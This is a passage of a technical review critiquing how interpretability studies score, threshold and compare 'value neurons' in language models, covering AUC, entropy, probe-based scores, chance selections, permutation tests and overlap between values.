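AUC = P(m⁺ > m⁻) + ½ P(m⁺ = m⁻)

An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron can't tell the groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. An AUC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the neuron always lower on texts for the value. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, allows for this by using 1 − AUC when a neuron's activations on a concept are mostly negative. The same adjustment would make sense in any gated layer, where a neuron can respond to a value with a large negative product.

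*ExpertLens* (2025) uses a related measure, average precision. It treats each neuron as a classifier and measures how well the neuron's activation picks out the texts that contain a concept. The method ranks the texts from highest activation to lowest. At each text that contains the concept, precision is the share of texts so far that contain it, and the score is the average of these values. For a neuron unrelated to the concept, the score roughly equals the share of texts in the whole set that contain it. The PVQ-40 has three power items and 37 others, so chance would be about 0.075, and a score of 0.3 would be four times that. With groups of equal size, a score of 0.3 would be worse than chance, which would be about 0.5.

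*Whispering Experts* (2024), which looked for neurons related to toxic language, chose AUC because a random classifier gets 0.5 however unequal the groups are. The two measures ranked the neurons similarly in that study. AUC would be easier to interpret when comparing one value's items with all the others, since the number of items differs between values.

Hu and colleagues score each neuron across all twelve of their values at once. For each value, they measure the neuron's activation frequency per token, then divide it by the sum over all twelve to get shares q₁ to q₁₂. They look for neurons with low entropy, H = −Σ qᵥ log qᵥ, which is zero if the neuron fires for only one value and reaches its maximum, log 12, if it fires equally often for all of them. The shares don't show how often the neuron fires overall, so a neuron active on three tokens in a million would get a perfect score if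 all three came from texts about patriotism. To avoid this problem in the version that finds language neurons, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes dropping neurons that are rarely active in any language.

### Three invented neurons

These scores can differ widely for the same neuron, as three examples show. Neuron A fires on 52% of the positive prompts and 48% of the reversed ones. Neuron B fires on every prompt, but twice as strongly on the positive ones. Neuron C fires on 5% of the positive prompts and 1% of the reversed ones.

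Most of the scores also depend on how strong the activations are. Suppose A and C have an activation of 1 when they fire and 0 when they don't, and B's activations are spread evenly between 1 and 3 on positive prompts and between 0.5 and 1.5 on reversed prompts.

| Neuron | Difference score δ | Difference in means D | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 points | 1.00 | 2.19 | 0.94 |
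| C | 4 points | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Su and colleagues would select neurons A and C, while a cut-off of 0.8 on Cohen's d selects only B. B separates the two groups far better than A or C, but its activation is always above zero, so it counts as firing 100% of the time in both groups.

A and C have the same difference score, but with equal numbers of positive and reversed prompts, the prompt is positive about 83% of the time when C fires and only 52% of the time when A fires. AUC is also the same for both, because it always equals ½ + δ/2 for a neuron that is either off or at one fixed strength. Cohen's d is three times as high for C, because C rarely fires and so its activation varies less. Entropy separates them most clearly when the positive and reversed prompts are treated as two categories. C scores 0.45, while A and B both score about 0.69, the maximum for two categories.

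The ranking by D depends on the activation strengths chosen for the example. If C's activation were 30 whenever it fired, its D would be 1.2 and it would rank above B, while its other scores would stay the same.

Which of the three neurons is best depends on the purpose. C is the best candidate for a neuron that detects something specific to the value, though it misses 95% of the positive prompts. B carries the most information about which group a prompt belongs to, but it is active on every prompt and could be tracking any gradual difference between the groups, such as tone. A passes the cut-off used by Su and colleagues, but it's hard to think of a purpose for which it would be the best choice.

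### Scores from the output weights

The scores so far measure what a neuron responds to. A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to a token's vector when it fires, and two studies use these weights to find value neurons.

One is *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, whose method is called NeVA. It first trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the vector h of a text's last token whether the text supports a value:

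P(text supports the value) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Training fixes the number c and the weights w, and w is a direction in the same space as the token vectors. The texts are the 100 matched pairs per value that the NeVA study took from Jin and colleagues, with 70% for training and 30% for validation. NeVA uses a layer only if the layer's probe is more than 95% accurate on the validation texts, which allows two mistakes in 60. The score of neuron k is the cosine of the angle between its output weights bₖ and the probe's direction:

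sₖ = (bₖ · w) / (|bₖ| |w|)

NeVA keeps the neurons with the largest cosines in either direction, and calls those with positive cosines value-aligned and those with negative cosines value-opposed.

The probe is a weak point. Token vectors in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, too many for 140 training texts to determine a unique direction. Many directions would classify the texts equally well, and each would rank the neurons somewhat differently. High accuracy on the validation texts shows that w separates the two kinds of text, but not that the model uses this direction when it expresses the value.

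Han and colleagues don't train a classifier. For each value they use the two directions described earlier, one for intrinsic and one for prompted expression, which they call value vectors. The two directions span a plane, and Han and colleagues project each neuron's output weights onto it. If u₁ and u₂ are two axes of length 1 at right angles in this plane, the score is the length of the projection:

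score = √((bₖ · u₁)² + (bₖ · u₂)²)

The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons and then sorts them by direction. The axis u₁ comes from a singular value decomposition of the two value vectors and represents what they share. The axis u₂ represents how they differ and points towards intrinsic expression, so −u₂ represents prompted expression. A neuron counts as shared, intrinsic or prompted if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the corresponding axis.

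If a neuron's projection has components of 0.4 along the shared axis and 0.2 along the intrinsic one, its score is 0.45 and it lies 27 degrees from the shared axis, so it counts as shared. With components of 0.4 and 0.3, the score rises to 0.5, but the angle is 37 degrees and the neuron belongs to no group. The three groups together cover half of the circle. Neurons that point away from the shared axis, and so write against the value in both conditions, fall in the other half and are left out, whereas NeVA would keep them as value-opposed.

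A neuron can count as "shared" even if it writes precisely along the intrinsic vector. If the two value vectors are equally long, the shared axis is halfway between them, so such a neuron is within 30 degrees of the axis and counts as shared whenever the vectors are less than 60 degrees apart. If the vectors differ in length, the axis is closer to the longer one. If they are also at right angles, the shared axis would be the longer vector, even though the two have nothing in common.

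### What the weights leave out

Once researchers have a direction, they can use the model's weights to score every neuron in a single calculation, without storing activations for a large set of texts. The NeVA study gives this saving as a reason for its approach. Weight-based scores also reflect what a neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron that detects talk of money but writes something unrelated to power would get a low score, even though it would score highly in many activation contrasts. However, the direction still comes from texts and inherits their confounds. If a security direction partly reflects computing vocabulary, neurons that write computing vocabulary will score highly.

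The score's main omission is how often and how strongly the neuron fires. A neuron whose output weights match the value direction perfectly may be active only on unrelated text, such as Portuguese recipes.

The scores also leave out the sign of the activation. In a gated layer the product can be negative, and an aligned neuron then pushes the model away from the value. The sign of the cosine is arbitrary on its own, because reversing the signs of both a neuron's output weights and its input weights outside the gate leaves the model's behavior unchanged. After this reversal, NeVA would label an aligned neuron as opposed. Han and colleagues would reclassify an intrinsic neuron as prompted, and a shared one would drop out of their groups. NeVA's editing rule compensates for this by using the sign of the current activation, provided that it measures the activation at the product. Han and colleagues'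 labels depend on the weights alone, so interpreting them requires knowing the usual sign of each neuron's activation.

The two scores also differ in that only the projection length depends on the magnitude of a neuron's output weights. Halving those weights halves the projection length, even if doubled activations exactly compensate. A neuron with tiny output weights can still rank first by cosine.

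A score that combines activations and weights would avoid these problems. In models such as Llama, each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the difference between two groups of answers is the sum of the differences that the individual parts contribute. For a value vector v,

v = Σₖ Dₖ bₖ + (the contribution of attention and of the input tokens)

where the sum runs over the neurons in all layers up to the one where v is measured, and Dₖ is the neuron's difference in mean activation, measured at the product. If û is the direction of v with length 1, neuron k contributes

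Dₖ (bₖ · û)

to the length of v. Changing a neuron's scale or sign affects both factors and leaves their product the same. A neuron that never fires contributes nothing, however well its weights align. None of the studies discussed here ranks neurons in this way.

The invented neurons show how much this could change the result. Their firing rates don't determine their output weights, so suppose the weight vectors all have length 1 and their cosines with the value direction are 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.25 for C. C then gets by far the highest NeVA score. But its mean activation differs by only 0.04 between the groups, so it contributes 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 to the value vector, while B contributes 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. When C fires, it pushes towards the value about six times as strongly as B does on average on positive prompts. But C doesn't fire on 95% of positive prompts. On those it adds nothing,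 and NeVA's edits have no effect on it because they multiply an activation of zero.

The combined score still measures only what a neuron writes directly along the direction. A neuron in an early layer might encode that the speaker is someone's boss, and later layers might use this to produce a more domineering answer. The neuron's output weights needn't resemble the direction for power, in which case no score based on that direction would find it.

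## Where the cut-off is set, and how many neurons pass by chance

After scoring the neurons, researchers have to choose a cut-off. Su and colleagues keep every neuron whose difference score is at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this selects under 0.4% of the neurons in each layer, or at most 57 of 14,336.

Hu and colleagues keep the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy across their twelve values when the texts are in English, and the lowest 2% when they are in Chinese. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 6,900 neurons for English and 9,200 for Chinese, counting all twelve values together. They then assign a neuron to every value for which its activation frequency exceeds another threshold, which they don't report.

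*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (NeVA) sets the percentage of neurons to select in each layer separately for each value and model. The percentage is mostly 3%, but 4% for power, security and tradition in Llama-2-13B. In Llama-3-8B, 3% is 430 neurons per layer, or about 6,900 per value across the edited layers, 11 to 26.

### A fixed score or a fixed share

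Su and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 3 points, so they would select no neurons if none reached it. Keeping the top 3% or the lowest 1.5% always selects some neurons, even if none has anything to do with the value.

NeVA's accuracy requirement for each layer's probe is a partial safeguard. A probe guessing at random would meet it about once in 600 trillion attempts, so the direction of a probe that passes separates the two kinds of text. But once a layer qualifies, the rule returns 430 neurons whether 5 or 5,000 neurons write along that direction.

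The cosines themselves would be more informative. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between a given direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If a layer's output weights were random, the top 3% of its 14,336 neurons would start at a cosine of about 0.034 in absolute value, and the largest would be around 0.06. Trained weights aren't random, so these figures are only rough guides, but a cosine of 0.04 wouldn't be remarkable.

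Han and colleagues also keep a fixed top percentage of neurons before sorting them into shared, intrinsic and prompted groups. They take the presence of all three groups as a sign that the two ways of expressing a value partly overlap. But random output weights would also produce all three groups, each with about a sixth of the kept neurons, because each group spans a sixth of the circle. A group would have to be clearly larger than that to count as evidence.

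Neither kind of rule measures how many value neurons a model has. A researcher who uses a fixed share chooses the number directly, and one who uses a fixed score influences it by choosing the cut-off. Su and colleagues take the small number they select as showing that a small subset of neurons strongly influences the model's values, but a cut-off of 1 point would have given them a larger subset, and one of 10 points a smaller one.

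### Cut-offs tuned for steering

Su and colleagues chose 3 points after trying several cut-offs on Llama-3.1-8B. For each cut-off, they edited the selected neurons with the same strength, had a language model rate how strongly the answers expressed the value, and had GPT-4o rate the quality of the text from 1 to 5. Low cut-offs selected many neurons and gave high value scores but poor text. As the cut-off rose, the value scores fell and the text improved. At 3 points, text quality had levelled off while the value scores were still fairly high. The pattern was similar for all four higher-order values, but Su and colleagues don't report this test for the other three models they studied.

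The NeVA study reports a similar test for achievement. Control success is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 mini judged to favour achievement, and fluency is the share it judged free of obvious grammatical problems.

| Share of each layer edited | Control success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 100% |
| 2% | 47% | 98% |
| 3% | 52% | 98% |
| 4% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 93% |

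The test set has 100 questions per value, so each control success figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The gain from 3% to 4% may be partly noise, and the results at 4% and 5% are indistinguishable. On these figures, 4% would have been the better choice for achievement, since it does not reduce fluency. The NeVA study uses 3% as a balanced setting that keeps fluency high for all ten values.

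This is a sensible way to tune a steering method, but it doesn't estimate how many neurons are tied to achievement. The best share depends on the strength of the edit. A somewhat stronger edit to 3% of the neurons raised control success to 61%, about the same as the weaker edit to 4%. The drop in fluency at 5% shows how much the model can be disturbed before its grammar suffers. It doesn't show that the last 1% of neurons had nothing to do with achievement, because editing genuine achievement neurons could disturb the model as much as editing any others.

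The NeVA study also describes no separate questions for tuning. If the researchers chose the share using the same questions on which they report their results, those results will look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

### A perfect score by luck

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

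*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. It runs the model on 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the randomized network has learned nothing, several directions in its activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

A search for value neurons tests far more candidates. Suppose a researcher ran Llama-3.1-8B on the 40 items of the PVQ-40 and looked for neurons that respond more strongly to every item for one value than to any other item. None of the value-neuron studies above selects neurons this way. Such a neuron would have an AUC of 1, which looks like perfect evidence.

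Now suppose a neuron's activations have nothing to do with values, so that every ordering of the 40 items is equally likely. Tradition has four items, and there are

40 × 39 × 38 × 37 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 91,390

ways to choose which four items come out on top. Only one of these is the four tradition items, so the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 91,390. With 458,752 neurons, we should expect about 5 to achieve it by luck. Power has only three items, so there are 9,880 possible top threes and about 46 lucky neurons.

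Real neurons rarely separate a value's items perfectly from the rest, so a researcher might set the cut-off at an AUC of 0.95. For power, this allows up to 5 of the 111 pairs of a power item and a non-power item to be in the wrong order. There are 16 ways to rank the three power items among the others within that limit, so the expected number of neurons that pass by chance is 16 times as high as when perfect separation is required.

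| Items for the value | Chance of a perfect score | Neurons expected with a perfect score | Neurons expected with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (power, hedonism, stimulation) | 1 in 9,880 | 46 | 743 |
| 4 (five of the values) | 1 in 91,390 | 5 | 191 |
| 5 (security) | 1 in 658,008 | 0.7 | 42 |
| 6 (universalism) | 1 in 3,838,380 | 0.1 | 15 |

Across all ten values, about 165 neurons would get a perfect score by chance. If the researcher also accepted neurons that respond least to a value's items, which makes sense in a gated layer, that number would double.

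Far fewer neurons pass by chance when a value has a few more items. The PVQ-RR has six power items among its 57. The probability that these six produce a neuron's six highest activations by chance is about one in 36 million, so the expected number of neurons that pass by chance falls from 46 to about 0.01.

These expected numbers hold even if the neurons aren't independent, but the actual number could then be very different. All the neurons respond to the same 40 sentences, so if the three power items happen to be the only ones that mention objects, hundreds of neurons may activate most strongly on those three.

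### Three points, and 80 descriptions

Su and colleagues have much more text than a questionnaire offers, with an average of 3,750 questions for each higher-order value on each side of the contrast. A difference score still varies by chance. If a neuron is active on a share p of the prompts on both sides, and each side has n independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

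For a neuron active half the time, with 3,750 prompts per side, the standard error of the difference in activation rate between the two sides is 1.2 percentage points. The cut-off of 3 points is then 2.6 standard errors from zero, and a neuron unrelated to the value would pass in one direction or the other 0.9% of the time.

However, the 3,750 prompts on each side contain only 80 different descriptions. Both sides use the same questions, so only the descriptions distinguish the value from its opposite. If one description of an obedient person mentions a garden, a neuron that responds to gardens may be active on every prompt with that description. Pairing the description with 47 different questions therefore doesn't provide 47 independent pieces of evidence about obedience.

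In the extreme case, a neuron's activity depends entirely on the description, so n is 80 and the standard error is 7.9 points. A difference of 3 points is then well within the noise, as the table shows for three firing rates. (The results for 90% and 99% are the same as for 10% and 1%.)

| Neuron's firing rate | SE, 3,750 independent prompts | Pass by chance | SE, 80 independent descriptions | Pass by chance |
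|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.9% | 7.9 points | About 70% |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 0.0015% | 4.7 points | About 50% |
| 1% | 0.2 points | Practically none | 1.6 points | About 5% |

The truth probably lies in between, but even a little dependence matters. Statisticians measure it with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if prompts with the same description are no more alike than other prompts and 1 if they all give the same result. With m prompts per description, the effective number of prompts is

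n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the questions are spread evenly over the descriptions, m is about 47. A correlation of only 0.1 then makes 3,750 prompts equivalent to about 670 independent ones. The standard error for a neuron active half the time rises to 2.7 points, and 27% of such neurons would pass by chance.

Su and colleagues select fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer, so most neurons can't be this noisy. Most must be active on nearly all prompts, active on almost none, or responding to the question itself, in which case the effect cancels out when activations are contrasted.

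The neurons able to reach 3 points are then mainly those whose sums lie close to zero, where a small change in wording can move the sum to either side of zero. If 1% of all neurons are like this, with firing rates near one half and a correlation of 0.1, chance would select about 0.27% of the model's neurons, which could be most of what Su and colleagues found. If only 0.1% are, chance would account for very little of it. The published figures aren't enough to tell which percentage is closer to the true one.

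A claim about conservation has to hold for new descriptions as well as the 80 that GPT-4o wrote, so description noise matters. If the 80 descriptions are treated as the whole test rather than a sample, the difference score is exact and description noise doesn't matter, but the result then applies only to those 80 texts.

The problem is worse for Hu and colleagues, whose 72,000 texts come from only 24 conflicts. Neurons that rarely fire can also get a perfect entropy score by chance. If a neuron fires on only three tokens, the chance that all three come from the same value's texts is 1 in 144, assuming each is equally likely to come from any of the twelve values. The real chance will be higher, because an unusual word tends to recur within a story. The additional threshold that Hu and colleagues set on activation frequency may remove such neurons, depending on its level.

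### Shuffling the labels

Instead of relying on formulas, researchers can measure how many neurons pass by chance with a permutation test. For conservation in ValueInsight, it would work like this:

1. Record each neuron's activity with all 160 descriptions, 80 for the value and 80 against it.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random 80 descriptions count as being for conservation.
3. Recalculate every neuron's difference score and count how many reach 3 points.
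4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.

If 1,500 neurons pass the cut-off with the real labels and an average of 300 pass with shuffled labels, about a fifth of the selected neurons probably passed by chance. Shuffling the labels preserves the real firing rates and the correlations between neurons, so this estimate doesn't require assumptions about either.

The researcher must shuffle whole descriptions rather than single prompts, because shuffling single prompts treats the 47 prompts that share a description as independent and underestimates the noise. With NeVA's matched pairs, one would swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, retrain the probe and measure how large the top 3% of cosines are. Counting the selected neurons would not help, because the top 3% is always 430 neurons per layer. With C-Voice, one could regroup the 24 conflicts into random pairs to test whether two conflicts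 about dedication have more in common than a conflict about dedication and one about patriotism.

To test a single neuron, one compares its real score with its shuffled scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for B shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. That is low enough when testing one neuron, but when testing 458,752 neurons, about 4,600 would pass a 1% cut-off by chance.

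### Correcting for 458,752 tests

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false selection below 5%, each neuron needs a p-value below 0.05/458,752, or about 1 in 9.2 million. Testing each neuron separately by shuffling would therefore take more than 9 million shuffles. Another method needs fewer shuffles. It records the highest score that any neuron gets in each shuffle, and sets the cut-off so that only 5% of these highest scores exceed it.

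With the PVQ-40, no neuron could pass the Bonferroni correction for any of the ten values. Even for universalism, the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 3.8 million, which isn't small enough. With the PVQ-RR, a neuron could pass for any value with six or more items.

For a search like this, avoiding every single mistake is stricter than necessary. Most researchers would accept a list of 500 neurons if they knew that about 50 were wrong. False-discovery control provides this kind of guarantee by limiting the expected share of false selections, q. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

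k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / (number of neurons)

and selects the first k neurons. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some common kinds of positive dependence.

For power on the PVQ-40, with q at 10%, at least 465 neurons would need a perfect score before the method selected any. This agrees with the earlier calculation, since we expect 46 perfect scores by chance, about a tenth of 465. If only 60 neurons had a perfect score, most would probably have it by chance, and the method would select none.

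These corrections tie the cut-off to a chosen error rate. A fixed cut-off of 3 points might give a false-discovery rate of 5% for one value and 60% for another, because the texts for some values vary more.

### New texts and random networks

A more direct check is to select neurons on some of the texts and test whether they pass again on the rest. A neuron that passed by chance will probably fail the second test. Of the 46 power neurons that passed by chance, fewer than one would be expected to get another perfect score on 40 new items divided among the values in the same way. Genuine value neurons would usually score somewhat lower the second time too, because a neuron is more likely to pass the cut-off when chance has raised its score.

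Related texts should be kept in the same part of the split. In ValueInsight, no description should appear in both parts, or a neuron that responds to an incidental detail in it, such as a garden, will pass the cut-off in both. With questionnaire items, one could select neurons on the PVQ-40 and test them on the PVQ-RR after removing items with nearly the same wording.

Shuffling the labels and testing on new texts will not reveal a confound. A neuron that responds to the harsher words in the reversed descriptions will score far higher than it would with shuffled labels, and it will pass again on new descriptions from the same prompt.

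Comparing the model with a copy whose weights are random can reveal part of this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews on 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT did better than guessing in every layer, but they did not differ significantly from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies in any layer, although the differences grew in later layers. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. If a random copy of Llama had nearly as many neurons above 3 points as the real one, the selection would reflect the vocabulary of the descriptions more than anything the model has learned.

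### What the studies checked

None of the three studies with cut-offs given above reports a permutation test, a correction for multiple testing or a repeat of the neuron selection on new texts. Han and colleagues use permutation tests, but to show that steering with intrinsic vectors gives more varied answers than steering with prompted ones.

Some of the studies hold out texts for other purposes. The validation texts in the NeVA study help rule out a meaningless direction, but not meaningless neurons along a good one. Hu and colleagues use separate test stories only to measure the effect of switching off the selected neurons, and these stories are about the same two conflicts per value. Su and colleagues take their 100 test questions per value from ValueInsight and don't say whether they excluded these questions from the search, though they also test on the PVQ-40 and another set of questionnaires.

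Su and colleagues and the NeVA study also edit randomly chosen neurons for comparison. This changes the model's answers much less than editing the selected neurons does, so the selection is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. But editing a set in which only one neuron in five was value-specific could also change the answers more than editing a random set, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how many of the selected neurons passed by chance.

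A permutation test would have taken little extra compute, because the researchers already had to run the model on every text to calculate difference scores or entropies, and shuffling the labels requires only the stored results.

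## Overlap between the neurons of different values

Researchers can count how many neurons the sets for two values share. If most power neurons are also benevolence neurons, neither set is specific to its value. If power shares neurons with achievement but not with benevolence, the pattern resembles Schwartz's circle, on which power and achievement are neighbours. Researchers need to know how many neurons two sets would share by chance before drawing either conclusion.

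### Counting shared neurons

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of neurons that are in both sets. The Jaccard index divides this count by the number of neurons in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 if the sets have no neuron in common and 1 if they are identical.

If we draw a neurons and then b neurons at random from a layer of N, we should expect a × b / N neurons to be in both sets. NeVA keeps 430 neurons per layer for most values in Llama-3-8B, and two random sets of that size would share

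430 × 430 / 14,336 ≈ 13

neurons, which is a Jaccard index of 0.015. The count has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so anything from 6 to 20 shared neurons would be unremarkable.

Larger sets overlap more, even when they are random:

| Share of the layer in each set | Neurons in each set | Shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 57 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 143 | 1.4 | 0.005 |
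| 3% | 430 | 13 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 1,434 | 143 | 0.053 |
| 30% | 4,301 | 1,290 | 0.18 |

A Jaccard index of 0.05 is therefore close to what chance would produce if each set contains 10% of the layer. If each set contains 3%, the same index means the sets share about 41 neurons, more than three times as many as expected by chance.

The Jaccard index can also mislead when the sets differ in size. If all 100 neurons in one set are also in another set of 1,000, the index is only 0.1. Dividing the observed number of shared neurons by the number expected by chance is more informative here, because we would expect only 7, and 100 is about 14 times that.

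Ecologists similarly ask whether two species live in the same habitats more often than chance would predict. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* tests the Jaccard index against a null model in which the two species occur independently. The same test would work here, with neurons in place of habitats and values in place of species.

The overlap expected under independence is too low a baseline for value neurons, however, because some neurons pass a cut-off easily whatever the value. Suppose that 143 neurons in a layer have activation sums so close to zero that small changes in wording flip their sign, and that the 57 neurons selected for each value all come from this group. Two values would then share about 57 × 57 / 143 ≈ 23 neurons, a hundred times the level in the table, even if none of the neurons responded to either value. Researchers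 can get a better baseline by shuffling the labels separately for each value, selecting two sets of neurons in the usual way and counting how many they share.

The choice of contrast also affects the measured overlap. If researchers compare each value with its own opposite, a neuron that responds to good conduct in general can be selected for every value. If they compare each value with all the others, a neuron active on both power and achievement is less likely to be selected for power, because its activity on achievement texts counts against it. The second design can miss overlap between neighbouring values that the first would detect, so overlap figures from different designs aren't comparable.

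### Justice and the rule of law

Hu and colleagues compared the neuron sets for their twelve Chinese Social Values. In Mistral-7B, the neurons for Justice and Rule of Law overlapped strongly whether the texts were in English or Chinese. This is unsurprising because the definition of Justice includes legal fairness, so a story about a bribed judge, for example, would suit either value.

The entropy rule can select neurons that respond to more than one value. A neuron that fires equally often for two values and never for the other ten has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, far below the maximum of 2.48.

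Overlap was generally stronger with the Chinese texts. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese has richer semantics and a more flexible vocabulary, so more neurons must be active together. A simpler explanation is that they kept 2% of neurons for Chinese and only 1.5% for English. The extra neurons raise the counts, and they are the least specific of those selected, since neurons are selected in order of entropy. Using the same percentage for both languages would show how much of the difference remains.

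Hu and colleagues also switched off each value's neurons by setting their activations to zero. They then gave the model test stories for all twelve values and asked it to rate its support for each of the two choices as a percentage. Support usually fell most for the value whose neurons they had switched off. Support for other values fell too, and Justice and Rule of Law consistently affected each other the most.

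"Mostly" is a lenient standard here, because the paper highlights a value if it is among the four that lose the most support. A value chosen at random would be among the top four of twelve a third of the time, and the intended value is still highlighted if three others lose more support.

Shared neurons could explain these side effects, but so could general damage to the model, or separate neurons whose outputs feed the same later computation. If a damaged model drifts towards giving each choice 50%, its support will fall for every value it used to favour. Switching off only the Rule of Law neurons that are not also Justice neurons could distinguish these explanations. If support for Justice fell just as much, the shared neurons would not be needed to explain the fall. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

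### The same layers, but which neurons?

Su and colleagues report how many neurons they selected in each layer. In each of the four models, the distribution looks similar for all four higher-order values. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the neurons are in the middle layers, around layer 15.

Values can have similar distributions across layers without sharing neurons. For example, two random sets of 50 neurons in layer 15 would have none in common about 84% of the time. The similarity might even come from the layers themselves, if the middle ones contain more neurons whose activation sums are close to zero. Selecting neurons with shuffled labels would test this, because the same peak would appear if the layers were the cause.

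Sets of neurons overlap more by chance across the whole model if they are concentrated in the same layers. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons spread over all 32 layers would share about 2. If both sets were drawn from the same four layers, they would share about 17. Researchers should therefore calculate the expected overlap for each layer and add up the results.

Su and colleagues discuss confusion between two of their values, self-enhancement and openness to change. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, neurons selected by CGVST, an older gradient-based method, raised self-enhancement slightly more than neurons selected by their own method did. They attribute this to "enjoying life", a Schwartz Value Survey item that they assign to both values. They also assign "pleasure" to both, so the two values share 2 of the 20 items on their combined lists.

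Shared items may well produce shared neurons, but this result is weak evidence of it. The scores were 4.32 and 4.28 on a five-point scale, a difference smaller than the spread that Su and colleagues report for either score. If "enjoying life" were the cause, we might also expect their method to do poorly on openness to change, but there it did better than CGVST in all four models. Their method also did worse than CGVST at reducing self-transcendence in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and "enjoying life" is not one of the self-transcendence items. A direct test would remove both shared items, select the neurons again and check whether the two sets have fewer in common.

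### Value leakage

Overlap can also appear in a model's behaviour as value leakage, when steering towards one value increases another. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* measures it with control success, the share of answers to its test dilemmas that favour a value. The leakage from value i to value j is

leak(i → j) = max(0, success on j when steering towards i − success on j without steering)

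The study then divides leakage by the gain from steering towards j directly:

gain(j) = success on j when steering towards j − success on j without steering

normalised leakage ratio = leak(i → j) / gain(j)

For example, NeVA raises control success for achievement from 6% to 52%, a gain of 46 points. If steering towards power raised achievement from 6% to 29%, the leakage would be 23 points and the ratio of leakage to gain would be 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that steering towards power increases achievement as much as steering towards achievement does.

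The ratio averages 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA over all 90 ordered pairs of different values in Llama-3-8B. The NeVA study concludes that editing neurons isolates values better.

However, the ratio also favours NeVA because NeVA has higher control success on all ten values, so its ratios would be lower even if both methods leaked equally. ConVA raises achievement only from 6% to 28%, a gain of 22 points, so a leakage of 23 points would give it a ratio of 1.05, compared with 0.5 for NeVA. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero, and the study describes ConVA's gains on some values, such as power and conformity, as limited or negligible. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods to the same control success on the target value, then compare their leakage in percentage points.

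The study's second measure avoids this problem. It adds up the leakage in points and groups it by the higher-order group it comes from. With ConVA, much of the leakage crosses between groups, while with NeVA most of it stays within the group. If leakage were equal for every pair of values, a group of three values would receive only 22% (2/9) of its leakage from steering towards its own members, and a group of two would receive 11%. NeVA's leakage is therefore much more concentrated within groups than it would be if spread evenly.

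Even so, leakage doesn't require shared neurons, because a dilemma about one value can also involve another. One of the achievement dilemmas asks whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm instead of moving to a career that excites her. A model steered towards power might well recommend the partnership because partners have money and authority, and its answer would count as leakage into achievement.

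Other causes could raise the scores for all ten values at once. The judge's instructions count any answer that weighs pros and cons as a failure, so making the model more willing to take sides could raise control success on many values. The option that serves the value also comes first in all four dilemmas printed in the study, so a model that said yes more often would appear to leak. These tendencies might explain leakage across groups, as with ConVA, but they don't explain why NeVA's leakage stays mostly within groups.

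There is also evidence that the side effects of steering depend on the model. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) steered two models with role prompts and with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. It used 2,525 sets of value scores, covering 101 roles and 25 features, to estimate a graph for each model showing which values influence which others. These graphs predicted side effects better than the reference graphs did, although some unexpected changes remained.

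### The circle or the words

Overlap between neighbouring values has two main explanations. The model may organise values much as people do, with power close to achievement, or the texts about power and achievement may use similar words, such as "boss", "promotion" and "success". Under either explanation, neighbours should share more neurons than opposites do.

Pellert and colleagues show that a rough version of the circle is already in the questionnaire's text. They used text embeddings, with no model ratings of the items, to place the 19 narrower values on a two-dimensional map. The three kinds of universalism were close together, and the two kinds of power were roughly opposite them.

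A circle among neurons selected with PVQ items would therefore not be evidence that the model holds values of its own. But this result doesn't tell us whether the wording or the meaning of the items produced the circle, because embeddings capture both. For example, "rich" and "wealthy" have similar embeddings. Repeating the analysis with word counts would help, since a circle that also appeared there would not depend on knowing what the words mean. Pellert and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen the questionnaire in training because it is online, but they don't consider this a crucial problem.

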